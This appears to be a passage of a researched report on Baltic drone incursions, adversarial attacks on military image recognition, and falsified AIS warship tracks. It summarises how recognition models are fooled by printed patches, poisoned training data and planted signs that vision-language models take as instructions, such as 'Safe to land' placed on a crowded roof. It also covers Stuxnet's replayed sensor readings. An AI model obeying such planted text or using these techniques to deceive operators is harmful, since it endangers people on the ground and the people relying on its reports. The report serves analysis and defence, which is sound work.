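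The claim that Ukrainian drones had a corridor through Estonia does not fit the numbers well. Herem said that Ukraine had used thousands of drones against Russian targets near Estonia during the period. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 2% of them entered Estonia. A real corridor would presumably carry far more drones, and NATO jets would not be shooting at them. Estonia has found no reason in the drones' surviving parts to doubt Ukraine's statement that it did not plan these routes.

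Independent experts disagree about whether Russia steers the drones to chosen places. BB.LV's *Experts explained how Russia redirects Ukrainian drones towards the Baltic states* (2026) reports that several specialists told The Telegraph that Russia may be redirecting drones with a mixture of jamming and false signals. Atlantic Council's *How Russia exploits drone incursions in the Baltics* goes further, saying Moscow is "deliberately engineering" the incursions to cause fear and political crises. *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, judges that claims of systematic takeover and redirection are "likely exaggerated" and that in most cases interference just causes navigation errors. A BBC review, which BB.LV's *Lost or Redirected?* (2026) summarized in June, found no definitive evidence for any explanation.

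Steering a drone to a particular building is hard. The attacker has to know where the drone is, keep its receiver locked onto the false signal, and adjust that signal as the drone moves. Precise control was difficult even for the Texas researchers in 2012, with their own drone hovering nearby. On a busy night, Russia would have to do this with some of the dozens of fast drones crossing a wide front. Pushing drones roughly westward is much easier. Most of the places where they came down, including lakes and fields, also look like poor targets.

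The oil depot is the best evidence of deliberate aiming, because a hostile planner might pick such a target, but AI on the drone could also explain the hit. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' center for autonomous systems, said that long-range drones contain early forms of AI that search for programmed targets, and that a drone may have hit the Latvian oil tanks because they looked like tanks in Russia. A Just Security article describes a similar scenario in which Russia only jams the drone. Without its satellite position, the drone falls back on its onboard software, which finds an oil terminal that matches its programmed target. Latvian officials have not confirmed any of this.

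If Kairišs is right, the recognition software correctly identified an oil tank, but the navigation system was wrong about which country the tank was in. An army that tested the two systems separately could easily miss this problem. Such an error can also make a drone appear to have been aimed at a place that no person on either side chose.

Russia may also not be aiming individual drones, but know where its interference tends to send them and continue because it doesn't mind. A Just Security article argues that after the incidents in March, the Russian operators must at least have been aware of the risk by May. This explanation probably fits the public evidence best, because it doesn't require difficult steering and is consistent with both the small share of drones that stray and the lack of any visible effort to prevent it. It would also explain why the governments find it so hard to settle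 the matter, since a wreck might show that a drone followed a false position, but not what the people who transmitted the signal intended.

### Whom the governments blamed

Although the drones were Ukrainian, all three Baltic governments blamed Russia. After the depot explosion, Latvia summoned Russia's chargé d'affaires and delivered a formal protest. bne IntelliNews' *Lithuania's PM apologises for communication failures during drone alerts* reported that Inga Ruginienė, Lithuania's prime minister at the time, described the incidents as a consequence of Russia's war. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, the Baltic governments are talking with Ukraine about technical and operational measures to keep the drones out of their airspace.

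The Baltic governments could reach this view quickly for reasons that Ardovia and Belmark would lack. Ukraine admitted the drones were probably its own and apologized, whereas the United States gave Iran no such help in 2011. The drones tend to arrive on nights when Ukraine is attacking Russian ports, so there is an obvious innocent explanation. They crash in friendly countries, which can check the wreckage against Ukraine's account. And the Baltic governments already trusted Kyiv and distrusted Moscow. That last reason is a little uncomfortable, because it would have led them to the same conclusion even if Ukraine had simply misrouted the drones.

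### What NATO did

NATO mostly responded by sending jets. Allied countries take turns policing Baltic airspace, which is why a Romanian pilot based in Lithuania shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia. That day, Lithuania's defense minister, Robertas Kaunas, said in The Baltic Times' *Lithuania says allied jets would shoot down threatening drones in its airspace* (2026) that allied jets would also shoot down any threatening drone over his country. A week later, President Gitanas Nausėda went further, saying in BNS's *Lithuania ready to shoot down aircraft violating airspace, says president* (2026) that the price of the missiles was not the main concern.

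The November chase showed the limits of this policy. Jets could not safely fire over a city, and when they did fire, a NATO missile came down in a member country. Earlier in May, radar had also failed to detect a drone that crashed in Lithuania's Utena district, and nearly a week passed before Kaunas confirmed that it was Ukrainian. Herem said that keeping Estonia's own weapons ready around the clock would require more than 1,000 people to serve year-round, which he thought unreasonable in peacetime.

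Kaunas said that Lithuania planned to combine its radar and sensor data in one place, where AI would help determine whether a signal came from a drone, a balloon or something else. Interceptor drones would then launch automatically, and a soldier would decide whether to destroy the target. This should help on nights like November 11, when both drones and balloons were present. But it would also create another combined picture that depends on the quality of the underlying data, and the soldier may have only minutes to question it.

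As of the end of May, NATO had condemned the incidents but had not threatened retaliation, and no member had invoked Article 5, the alliance's mutual defense clause. After the March incidents, no Baltic government had signaled that it would ask for formal consultations under Article 4, according to UNDEF's *Varios drones ucranianos impactaron en tres estados bálticos, ¿Rusia los redirigió?*.

### Why the incidents have not led to retaliation

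One reason for the restraint is that the drones did little damage. They broke a chimney and some empty oil tanks, and the reports of the Baltic incidents mention no deaths. A government can more easily wait for the facts when there is little public pressure to avenge anyone. Another reason is that the drones came from Ukraine, a friendly country. Retaliating against Ukraine would have made no sense, and retaliating against Russia would have meant punishing it for a signal that diverted the drones rather than for using a weapon of its own.

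On May 29 a drone hit an apartment block in the Romanian city of Galați and wounded two people. Romania said it was Russian. This time the sender was hostile and the harm was worse, but NATO still did not retaliate. Romania's foreign minister spoke only of possible Article 4 consultations, and NATO's secretary-general promised to defend "every inch" of allied territory. So a friendly sender can't fully explain the restraint. The harm in Galați was also limited, and it was possible to believe that Russia had been aiming at Ukraine, just across the border. Those two reasons apply to both cases and probably matter more.

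Formal consultation within the alliance probably mattered less, since the Baltic governments held back in March without opening Article 4 talks. Informal contact may have mattered more. A country whose air defense depends on other countries' jets has good reason to ask them before doing anything drastic, and the delay can be useful when the facts are unclear. A simpler explanation is that neither side wants a war. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung sees little sign that Russia seeks or is prepared for a conventional fight with NATO.

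If Latvia cannot prove that Russia aimed at the depot, it will find a military response hard to justify to allies. But WTOP's *The Baltic flank is now a live escalation zone* treats this uncertainty as the main danger, because Russia can push a drone into a Baltic country and then accuse that country of helping Ukraine attack. On November 30 Russia's foreign ministry said it would take Estonia's hostile actions into account in its military planning. If Russian officials believe their own claim about the corridor, they see each stray drone as more evidence of it.

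The risk of a death grows with each drone that comes down. If, purely for illustration, each one had a 2% chance of killing somebody, the chance of at least one death would be about 11% after six drones, the number that fell in Estonia, and about 45% after 30. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung expects Ukrainian strikes on Russia to keep growing, and each chase adds the risk of a missile landing in the wrong place. A deadly incident could also come at a bad moment. The November 11 alerts happened during talks between Russian and Ukrainian officials in Abu Dhabi.

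However, by November, Baltic officials had seen many of these drones, knew roughly when to expect them and had a working explanation. An unfamiliar blip is more likely to cause panic than another stray drone. Latvia's government fell after the May incidents, while later ones led mainly to alerts and complaints about radar. This may be a sign that familiarity reduced panic, though Latvia's coalition may have been fragile anyway.

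But familiarity with stray drones would also help an attacker. If officials expect every unidentified drone to be a lost Ukrainian one, Russia could send one of its own along the same route and gain some time before anyone responded. Sometimes the owner is unclear even after a drone is found. On September 1 a resident of the Romanian village of Viisoara found a damaged drone in a field. It contained explosives, and its origin was still unclear that evening.

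## Tests of whether military image recognition can be fooled

The Iranian and Baltic cases both involve navigation. In experiments, researchers have also tried to deceive recognition software, usually by making it miss a vehicle. This works very well when they can edit the image file, but much less reliably when they print a pattern, put it on a vehicle and photograph it from above. In those tests, a few dozen meters of extra height can determine whether the pattern works.

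### How software labels an image

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for the brightness of red, green and blue. A recognition model, usually a neural network, multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers. The early layers respond to edges and patches of color, and later ones to combinations such as a row of wheels. A detection model, the kind most useful on a drone, then draws boxes around parts of the picture and gives each box a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software drops every box that scores below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a drop in score from 0.51 to 0.49 is enough to keep an object off the operator's map.

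The score is not the chance that the label is right, and a model can give a high score to something quite unlike anything in its training set. The model may also rely on features a person would not use. For example, if most of the rocket launchers in the training pictures stood on sand, the color of the sand may count toward the label.

Adversarial examples exploit this. The software that trains a model can calculate how the score would change if any one pixel became slightly brighter or darker. An attacker makes the same calculation and changes every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the score. In the simplest possible model, the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and changing each value by a small amount ε in the worst direction moves the score by

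ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

where the w's are the weights. A tiny picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If the weights average 0.02 in size and each value changes by 1% of its range, the score moves by about 0.6. That takes a confident 0.9 down to 0.3, and a person would hardly notice the difference. Real networks are more complicated, but for very small changes they behave roughly like this.

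The same method can raise the score a program gives to a wrong label. The RAND study of hidden objects, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), cites a 3D-printed turtle whose surface pattern made a vision program label it a rifle.

### Four points of attack

An attacker can interfere with recognition at four points:

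- He can change the scene, by putting a dummy launcher, a camouflage net or a specially calculated pattern in front of the camera.
- He can change the image in transit, after the camera has recorded it and before the model or the analyst receives it.
- He can corrupt the training data, so that the model learns something false before the drone ever flies.
- He can plant text in the scene, if the software is a vision-language model. Such a model takes pictures and words together and answers in words, and it may treat a sign in the picture as an instruction.

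Most published experiments change the scene. Changing the image in transit gives the attacker far more control, but requires breaking into the aircraft, its link or the network behind it. Zhang and colleagues excluded such attacks from their study because an attacker with that access could also launch more destructive ones. The 2025 survey *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* argues that, given access, ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones.

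### Printed patterns from the air

The most careful recent test is by Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They designed a decal for a vehicle's roof or cargo bed, using only colors that their own printer could reproduce, and first tried it in simulated aerial images. They had full access to two of the models they attacked and none to the others. Against one of those two, which labels an image pixel by pixel, the results with the camera looking almost straight down were:

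| Height of the camera | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 19 to 30 m | 69% |
| 30 to 40 m | 18% |
| 40 to 50 m | 7% |
| 50 to 63 m | 4% |

Height mattered because each pixel covers more ground from higher up, so the fine parts of the pattern blur into an average color. At one setting that Shrestha and colleagues used, a pixel covered 5.6 cm, so a decal two meters wide was only about 36 pixels across. Across all heights, the decal succeeded 29% of the time when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical, and never when it was more than 60 degrees off. Light mattered less than angle, with success rates of 17% in the morning and 11% in the evening.

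The choice of model mattered most. At a similar angle, the same decal fooled one pixel-labeling model about 1% of the time and another 88% of the time. Against four detectors, which draw boxes around objects, it succeeded only 3% to 7% of the time, and a decal of the same size without the calculated pattern did nearly as well. Much of the apparent success of attacks on detectors may therefore come from covering part of the vehicle, whatever the pattern.

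The team then printed the decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to real heights of about 12 to 49 meters. The decal failed in all 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range and succeeded only once, at the closest range, below the simulated heights. These failures are limited evidence that the decal doesn't work. Shrestha and colleagues calculate that 21 failures would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 13%, and the simulated rate was 12%. The team ran the photographs through a box-drawing detector, a kind of model that the decal had barely affected in simulation. Even at a 7% success rate, 21 failures would happen by chance nearly one time in four.

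Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report much better results for the attacker. They knew everything about their target, YOLOv3, a popular detector that is several years old. When they edited images to add a pattern calculated to fool the detector to car roofs, its average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, fell from 56% to 6%. But a random pattern of the same size caused most of that drop, lowering it to 20%. Woo and Lee conclude that the calculated pattern causes most of the damage. Their figures for the detector's confidence support this conclusion, but those for average precision are evidence against it.

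Even without an attacker, simulated fog, rain, snow and changes in lighting reduced the detector's precision on unaltered cars from 56% to 34%.

Woo and Lee report real-world results from paper patterns placed on and around cars, recorded from a building at 40 meters and a drone at 60 meters. On the street, a pattern on the roof cut the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. In the car park, confidence fell to between 21% and 75% of normal. Patterns on the ground around the car were the strongest in the digital test but generally weaker outdoors, so a digital ranking is a poor guide to which attack will work.

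These figures are probably older than the paper. Its table of real-world results credits Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), who filmed a side street and a car park from the same heights for *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They also designed their patterns using pictures of those two places, which an attacker in a war could rarely do. A detector can also lose confidence and still report the vehicle. A score of 0.9 that drops to 75% of its value is still about 0.68, high enough to appear on many screens.

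*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a test in which researchers projected camouflage onto scenes with 3D-printed models, including a toy-sized sedan. The detector missed the vehicle in every sample, but they had so few samples that they considered the usual measure of precision unreliable.

### RAND's case against the threat

Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a high desert site while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 meters). They had exact copies of the three models they wanted to fool. In the digital test, their patterns reduced detection to nearly zero. On the real Jeep, the patterns confused the software at low altitude, sometimes making it treat one Jeep as two objects. They stopped working above about 100 feet (30 meters) because the camera could no longer resolve them. The simulated decal of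 2026 lost most of its effect at a similar height.

Military drones often fly much higher than that, or look at their targets from far to one side. The RAND team estimated that at such distances a pattern might have to be at least as large as a football field. A pattern that size could hide a fixed site but would hardly be practical for a truck. They also calculated that, in video at 30 frames per second, even a pattern that worked in 99% of frames would expose the vehicle every 3.3 seconds. This argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that failures fall at random among the frames. A pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next, which looks almost the same.

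The team argues more broadly that ordinary tricks are cheaper and often work better. In their clearest example, which involves sound rather than images, a sophisticated attack on software that identifies speakers reduced its accuracy from 82% to 70%, while slightly lowering the quality of the recording reduced it to 32%. Ordinary camouflage can also fool the analyst. A calculated pattern is useful mainly where nobody looks at the picture, since a person can usually tell that there is a truck under the colorful sticker.

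Using several types of sensor makes the attacker's job harder, since a printed pattern doesn't affect radar. The RAND team simulated vehicles fitted with small metal reflectors, which appear as bright spots in radar images, and the recognition software's precision fell from 57% to 32%. After the team retrained the software on such images, its precision recovered to 56%. The reflectors would also have drawn attention to whatever they were hiding. But sensors can fail together. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after two of its three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a simple majority vote between sensors would not have helped.

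RAND's reassuring findings apply to only part of Ardovia's problem. Zhang and colleagues studied attacks designed to hide objects, but not decoys or digital tampering. Their study therefore covered neither the false alarm in the scenario nor the hacking that causes it.

### What later work has added

The 2026 tests mostly support RAND's findings on printed patterns, but they show that the choice of model matters more than RAND's single experiment could reveal. Later work at short range is more worrying. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes a patterned umbrella that makes a commercial drone misjudge its distance and approach the person it is following. The researchers tested it outdoors on a small DJI drone and never had to aim the umbrella more than once. But that drone's tracking function works only up to 20 meters, and they left longer ranges to future work.

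In March 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began seeking teams for SABER, a program in which mock attackers try to defeat military AI under realistic conditions. Earlier demonstrations had mostly taken place in laboratories, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). SABER's test drone has color and thermal cameras. The attackers must consider several sensors at once and will receive varying amounts of inside information, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The program could therefore settle two of the questions that RAND left open.

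As of early December 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published any SABER test results. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* described a plan for four months of preparation, nine months of tests on ground vehicles, and then tests on drones. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February. If the program started around then, the drone tests will not begin until about spring 2027.

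SABER's main contribution so far is a broader view of where the weaknesses are. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media that earlier work was "overly focused on the model" and that an enemy could also attack the sensors, the data links or the supply of training data.

### Text that a model takes as an instruction

Planted text is the newest of the four methods. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put misleading signs in front of vision-language models that controlled vehicles or advised on what to do. The signs' highest success rates were 95.5% against a system that picks out objects in aerial images, 72.8% against a simulated drone choosing an emergency landing site, and at least 87% against a real robotic ground vehicle.

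These attackers needed less inside knowledge than those who calculate patterns. They had no access to the model's weights or training data, but they knew the vehicle's task and standing instructions and could test signs on the model beforehand. This preparation mattered because a sign reading "Proceed" did not get a driving model that had stopped for pedestrians to move forward, but the same word in different colors did.

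*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) says that earlier attacks of this kind often worked poorly in real-world conditions, and proposes a method meant to work better. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) repeats the landing experiment with the words "Safe to land" on a roof full of people, and looks for a defense. Telling the model to ignore all text would be a bad defense because some signs should be obeyed, such as the "Road Closed" sign that an unprotected model drove past in the same paper's driving test.

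The small recognition models on cheap drones cannot read, so a sign addressed to the software would not affect them. The risk arises if Ardovia uses a vision-language model to fly the drone or summarize its pictures for analysts. A person who checked the original image would probably notice the sign.

### Corrupted training data

There is much less public evidence about corrupted training data, usually called data poisoning, in military image recognition. *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025) lists it among the main threats. In principle, an attacker who slips mislabeled or altered pictures into the training set can teach the model to ignore one type of vehicle, or to report a launcher whenever a harmless mark appears. The model would then perform normally in tests that don't include the mark.

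An army's need for fresh pictures may make it easier for an attacker to corrupt its image recognition model in advance. Ukrainian firms use small datasets and retrain often, so each picture has more influence on the model and each retraining gives the attacker another opportunity. Many of the pictures also show enemy vehicles, whose appearance the enemy controls. RAND suggests retraining a model on the tricks that have fooled it, but this has the same drawback because the attacker chose the tricks. Still, corrupting a model in advance takes patience and access, and the attacker cannot be sure that the corrupted version will be in use during a crisis.

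### Synthetic pictures of military equipment

An attacker who can add images to a reconnaissance feed may not need to trick the recognition software, because he can insert a fake picture showing what he wants the army to believe. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025), a report for the Swiss defense procurement agency, divides military images into those that serve as a sensor's output and those meant to influence people. A synthetic picture of rocket launchers in a reconnaissance feed would be meant to influence people but would pass for sensor output.

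Image generators learn by removing random noise from real photographs step by step, until they can start from pure noise and produce a new picture to match a written description. According to Meier, this lets a deceiver describe exactly the scene he wants and produce it in very large numbers, without equipment or a photographer. The deceiver also doesn't need to reuse old photographs, which an analyst could expose as fakes by finding the originals.

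Belmark probably has less use for large numbers of fakes than a propagandist would, since a hundred pictures of launchers on a quiet border would look suspicious. But a few fakes in different places could support one another. According to Meier, a Soviet campaign used an Indian newspaper in 1983 to plant the false story that the US Army had created AIDS, and the story gained credibility as it passed through other countries' media, reaching an American television network in 1987. If Belmark posted a synthetic photograph of the same launchers on social media, an all-source analyst might count it as independent confirmation of the drone's report.

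Older fakes often contained visible clues. Meier shows a First World War photograph with a doctored sky, and another, supposedly of a captured German trench, in which the British soldiers look so relaxed that the photographer may have staged it. In a drone feed, the more useful clues are likely to come from comparing each image with other information, to check that the shadows fit the time of day, the road matches the map, and the launchers don't suddenly appear between one frame and the next. A single still image is much easier to fake convincingly than a minute of video, which is another drawback of drones that send only a small image to save bandwidth.

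### What Belmark could achieve, and what it would have to know

Of the four harms, hiding a real threat has the most experimental support. It is plausible against a small drone that flies low, looks almost straight down and relies on one camera and one model. A printed pattern is unlikely to work against a large drone at a great height, and Belmark would do better to use a net or a barn.

The umbrella and the simulated landings suggest that an attacker could plausibly endanger the drone's own side over short distances, though in both cases the most likely loss is the drone itself. The image tests give almost no evidence that an attacker could make the drone report a real object in the wrong place. False navigation signals are much better suited to that.

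The harm in the scenario comes from a false report of a threat, the kind of deception researchers have tested least from the air. The turtle shows that software can mistake a harmless object for a weapon, but a person looking at the picture would recognize a turtle. Better options for Belmark would be to build a dummy launcher, which can fool people too and requires no knowledge of Ardovia's AI, or to alter the drone's data.

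How much Belmark must know depends on which of these attacks it tries. In a digital test on small pictures of everyday things, Zhang and colleagues reduced a model's accuracy from 73% to 8% when they knew everything about it, and to 18% when they knew nothing about its design or training data. So keeping the model secret protects Ardovia only a little if the attacker can edit every pixel. For a printed pattern, the attacker also has to predict the camera's height and angle, which the drone's owner chooses. In all the outdoor tests on cars described here, the attacker also had an exact copy of the model. Belmark might get a copy from a crashed Ardovian drone, but Ardovia could have retrained the model by the time the pattern was ready.

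Belmark needs to know very little about how the recognition model works to insert a false picture, because any competent model should label a realistic image of a launcher as a launcher. Belmark does need access to the drone or its link, and enough knowledge of the terrain, the camera and the flight path to make the picture fit the drone's video. It could get much of that knowledge from hours of intercepted video.

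## False warship positions in public tracking data, 2020 to 2021

Researchers have rarely tested whether they can make a drone report a threat that is not there. But between August 2020 and July 2021, someone made public maps of ship traffic show warships in places they had never sailed to, including American and British ships in waters that Russia claims. The case is good evidence about the scenario's second step because nobody could tell the false positions from real ones at first glance, although it involved no drones or AI and the maps were not a military feed.

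### How ships report their positions

Ships avoid collisions partly by using the Automatic Identification System, or AIS. Each ship's radio broadcasts its identity, position, course and speed to everyone nearby. Most large ships on international voyages must do this. Warships are exempt, but many broadcast near ports and in busy waters, and the US Navy has done so more often since two collisions in 2017. A warship usually appears under a generic name such as "Netherlands Warship", but its radio also sends an identification number, and public websites list the numbers of many warships.

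Antennas on shore pick up these broadcasts from up to about 60 miles (100 km) away, and satellites cover the open sea. Both send data to websites such as MarineTraffic, which show the ships on a map. Some sites also accept positions from outside contributors and pass them on to other data providers.

A forger can transmit a fake radio message, which real ships nearby would also receive, or send invented positions to a tracking website, which doesn't affect the ships' own screens. Romeo Squared (2021) quotes the Danish naval analyst Anders Puck Nielsen, who warned that the second method was becoming very common.

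People had known for years that the tracking system could show false vessels. *Phantom Ships Expose Weakness in AIS Vessel-Tracking System* (Arnsdorf, 2013) reported that the security company Trend Micro had put imaginary vessels into the system to expose its flaws. One was an American ferry shown sailing to North Korea.

### How Bjorn Bergman found the false tracks

Bjorn Bergman is a data analyst for SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, two environmental groups that monitor activity at sea. He explains in Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* that the first invented tracks he and his colleagues found were harmless. They showed groups of sailing boats hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic, even though antennas on shore had supposedly received their positions. The boats came from a website that ran simulated races, and somebody had fed their positions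 into a public tracking site.

Then a Swedish newspaper reported that nine Swedish navy vessels had appeared on AIS as if on maneuvers in February 2021. The navy confirmed that the positions were false, which gave Bergman a set of known false messages to study. AIS messages contain more technical information than a ship's screen displays, and he found a pattern in it that was specific to the false positions. He then searched a global database for the pattern and found it in the tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels. His article doesn't describe the pattern, which is probably wise, since a forger who knew it could remove it.

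Another clue was that all the suspicious positions had come through antennas on shore and none through satellites. One position, near Kiel in Germany, came from a receiver in Gdynia, Poland, more than 300 miles away. But nearby receivers had supplied others, so checking the distance between each reported position and its receiver would not have exposed every false track.

Finally, Bergman compared the tracks with pictures from two European Space Agency satellites. Sentinel-1 uses radar, which works through cloud, passes over any place in Europe about every other day and reliably detects ships longer than 50 meters. Sentinel-2 takes more detailed photographs but needs clear skies. Bergman found pictures that matched a time and place on the suspicious tracks of 15 vessels from seven countries, and in every case the sea there was empty. He also checked the same vessels at times when their messages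 looked normal, and each time the picture showed a ship at the reported position. This second check showed that the satellites could detect these ships and that the pattern separated false positions from real ones.

In September 2020, AIS showed the 100-meter American survey ship Bruce C. Heezen sailing through the North Sea into the Baltic. The radar picture showed two much smaller Norwegian trawlers nearby but no survey ship. Four days after supposedly entering the Baltic, the ship broadcast a normal position off Virginia. To get there in that time, it would have had to cross the Atlantic at roughly 40 knots. That same month, the British aircraft carrier Queen Elizabeth appeared off Ireland with five British, Dutch and Belgian warships. A satellite photograph showed none of them, and news reports and other photographs placed all six in port elsewhere.

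All 15 tracks that Bergman checked were false, which is strong evidence but doesn't prove that all the other suspicious tracks were false too. If only 82% of the suspicious tracks were false, Bergman would still have had about a 5% chance of getting this result. Some of the most alarming tracks have no picture to check them against. One showed the American destroyer Roosevelt four nautical miles inside Russian waters near Kaliningrad. Another showed the destroyer Laboon passing through the Kerch Strait, which Russia had closed to foreign warships, on June 17, 2021. The U.S. Navy says Laboon was in Constanța, Romania, from June 18, but this doesn't rule out the voyage, because a destroyer could get there from the strait in a day. The better evidence against both voyages is that nobody reported a confrontation.

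SkyTruth still uses the satellite check. Its *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) reports that the 333-meter tanker Skipper was missing from a radar image of its reported location. The ship's own operators had probably falsified the position.

### The false voyage of HMS Defender

On June 18, 2021, the British destroyer Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen arrived in Odesa, Ukraine. That night MarineTraffic showed both ships leaving port and sailing to within two nautical miles of the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. A live webcam showed that they stayed at the dock in Odesa the whole time, about 180 miles away, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites*.

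The false positions reached MarineTraffic through a receiving station in Chornomorsk, a town close to Odesa. An antenna there could not normally receive signals from a ship near Sevastopol, since the distance is about three times its usual range. The same data also went to other tracking websites, so anyone who checked a second site might have mistaken the repeated data for confirmation. British doctrine warns against this kind of circular reporting.

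On June 29, tracking sites again showed a false warship position. They placed the American destroyer Ross about five miles off Crimea with a Ukrainian patrol boat, while a webcam showed the destroyer in Odesa. The US Navy later confirmed that the Ross had been in port.

### The real confrontation on June 23

On June 23, between these two false voyages, Defender made a real voyage from Odesa toward Batumi, Georgia, through waters off Crimea that Britain regards as Ukrainian and Russia regards as its own. Hansard's *Exercises in the Black Sea* (2021), the official record of a statement to the British Parliament, describes this as innocent passage, the right of any ship to cross another country's territorial waters peacefully.

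Russia said that a patrol ship had fired warning shots and that an aircraft had dropped four bombs along the destroyer's route, according to *The HMS Defender Incident*, from the American Society of International Law. Britain denied that anyone had fired at the ship and said the Russians were holding an exercise nearby. Janes, the defense publisher, noted that a BBC correspondent on board had reported more than 20 Russian aircraft. Cranfield University's *HMS Defender* found that the two governments agreed only that the ship had briefly entered territorial waters off Crimea without asking permission.

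Published accounts disagree about the destroyer's distance from the coast. ASIL gives about 9 km, while the destroyer's AIS broadcasts put it about 1.8 nautical miles inside the 12-mile limit, or roughly 19 km from shore.

No public evidence shows that the forged voyage led to the real clash. Russian warships had been watching Defender before it reached Odesa, and on June 23 Russian forces were responding to a ship they could see. *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender*, by Peter Roberts of the British defense think tank RUSI, treats the two as separate incidents. He argues that Britain had to challenge Russia's claim to the waters and Russia had to be seen defending it, so the encounter surprised neither side. He adds that escalation "is more deliberate than is usually realised".

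That is a reasonable objection to the scenario, in which escalation is an accident. But Roberts was describing a daylight encounter between professional forces that could see each other, whereas Ardovia's commander cannot see the launchers he is about to shell.

Bergman's concern is closer to the scenario. Defender was broadcasting its position as it passed Crimea, so Britain had a public record of its steady course. If the ship had switched AIS off, a forger could have published a track that showed it closer to shore or maneuvering aggressively, at a time when it was in fact near Crimea and Russia was angry. A webcam in Odesa could not have disproved that track, because the ship was no longer in port.

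### Who made the tracks

Nobody has established who made the false tracks or how they got into the data. Bergman suspects that the tracks were generated by a program like the one used for the simulated sailing races. He first thought the false positions came through a single shore station, but several stations had reported them.

Russia is usually suspected of the forgeries. Most of the ships belonged to NATO countries or their partners, and many of the tracks ran through Russian waters or waters off Crimea. *Radiofrequency Interference Strategies Targeting Marine Navigation Systems* (Westbrook, 2023) lists making navies look more provocative than they are among the main uses of such forgeries. In Bateman's *HMS Defender*, Nielsen suspected that the false tracks were a message to the crews that "we know what you're up to". This would make sense if the forger, like many observers, expected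 the real passage.

Russia had a motive to falsify the positions, but the evidence that it did so is weaker. Two of the nearly 100 ships were Russian, and their tracks entered Ukrainian and Polish waters. Todd Humphreys, who led the drone test in Texas in 2012, first thought Russia was probably responsible. After seeing the Russian ships, he said in Iowa Public Radio's *More Than 100 Falsified Ship Locations Cause Confusion At Sea* (2021) that Russia might have included its own ships to divert suspicion, but that a third party was also possible. The technical skill required also rules out few suspects. In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *UK Warship victim of Russian Cyberattack* (2021), Humphreys said it was "easy to gin up a fake AIS signal" for the destroyer.

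A single forger, or several using the same software, is a more likely source of the false tracks than the ships' crews. Goward (2021), in *Who "Moved" the Position of a U.S. Navy Ship*, raises the possibility that the NATO crews programmed their own equipment to annoy or confuse the Russians. A transmitter on a ship in Odesa would explain why a nearby station received the signal. But Bergman found a similar pattern in the false tracks of ships from many navies, including Russia's, so the crews of all those ships would have had to cooperate.

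### Stuxnet's false readings

A state has reportedly falsified data inside a closed, well-guarded site at least once. Stuxnet, a computer worm that became public in 2010, attacked centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Sanger (2012), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, attributes it to the United States and Israel, citing unnamed officials. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, found two attacks in the code. The earlier one raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges while replaying 21 seconds of normal sensor readings in a loop, so that neither operators nor automatic alarms would detect the change. The later one changed the speed of the rotors and suspended the program that updated the readings, so a display would have kept showing the old, normal speed.

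Sanger reports that the Iranians could not explain the breakages, shut down whole groups of 164 machines when a few failed, and fired staff. According to talk at the UN's nuclear agency, they came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. This account is secondhand, and the officials had reason to exaggerate their success. Langner points out that Natanz's problems in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. But if the account is right, it supports Jacob Simpson's expectation that a single deception can make people doubt true reports too.

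### Open data and military feeds

In each of these cases, the false data could be caught by checking a source that the forger did not control: a webcam, a satellite or a person standing next to the machine. A second source helps more the more independent it is of the first, so a second tracking website added almost nothing. The second source also has to be available in time. The webcam exposed the false voyage of the Ross within hours, but Bergman's analysis took months. Ardovia's commander has minutes, and a disputed border is unlikely to have a public webcam.

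Falsifying a military feed should be much harder than falsifying AIS. Westbrook notes that AIS has no encryption or authentication, so a receiver cannot check who sent a message. Anyone with the right radio can transmit, and some websites accept positions from contributors. Adding digital signatures would help, but Humphreys said this would mean replacing hundreds of thousands of ships' radios. A military drone's link normally has such protection, though American Predators sent video without it for years. But a signature only proves which device sent a message, so if Belmark controlled the drone's software, the drone would send its false report with a valid signature.

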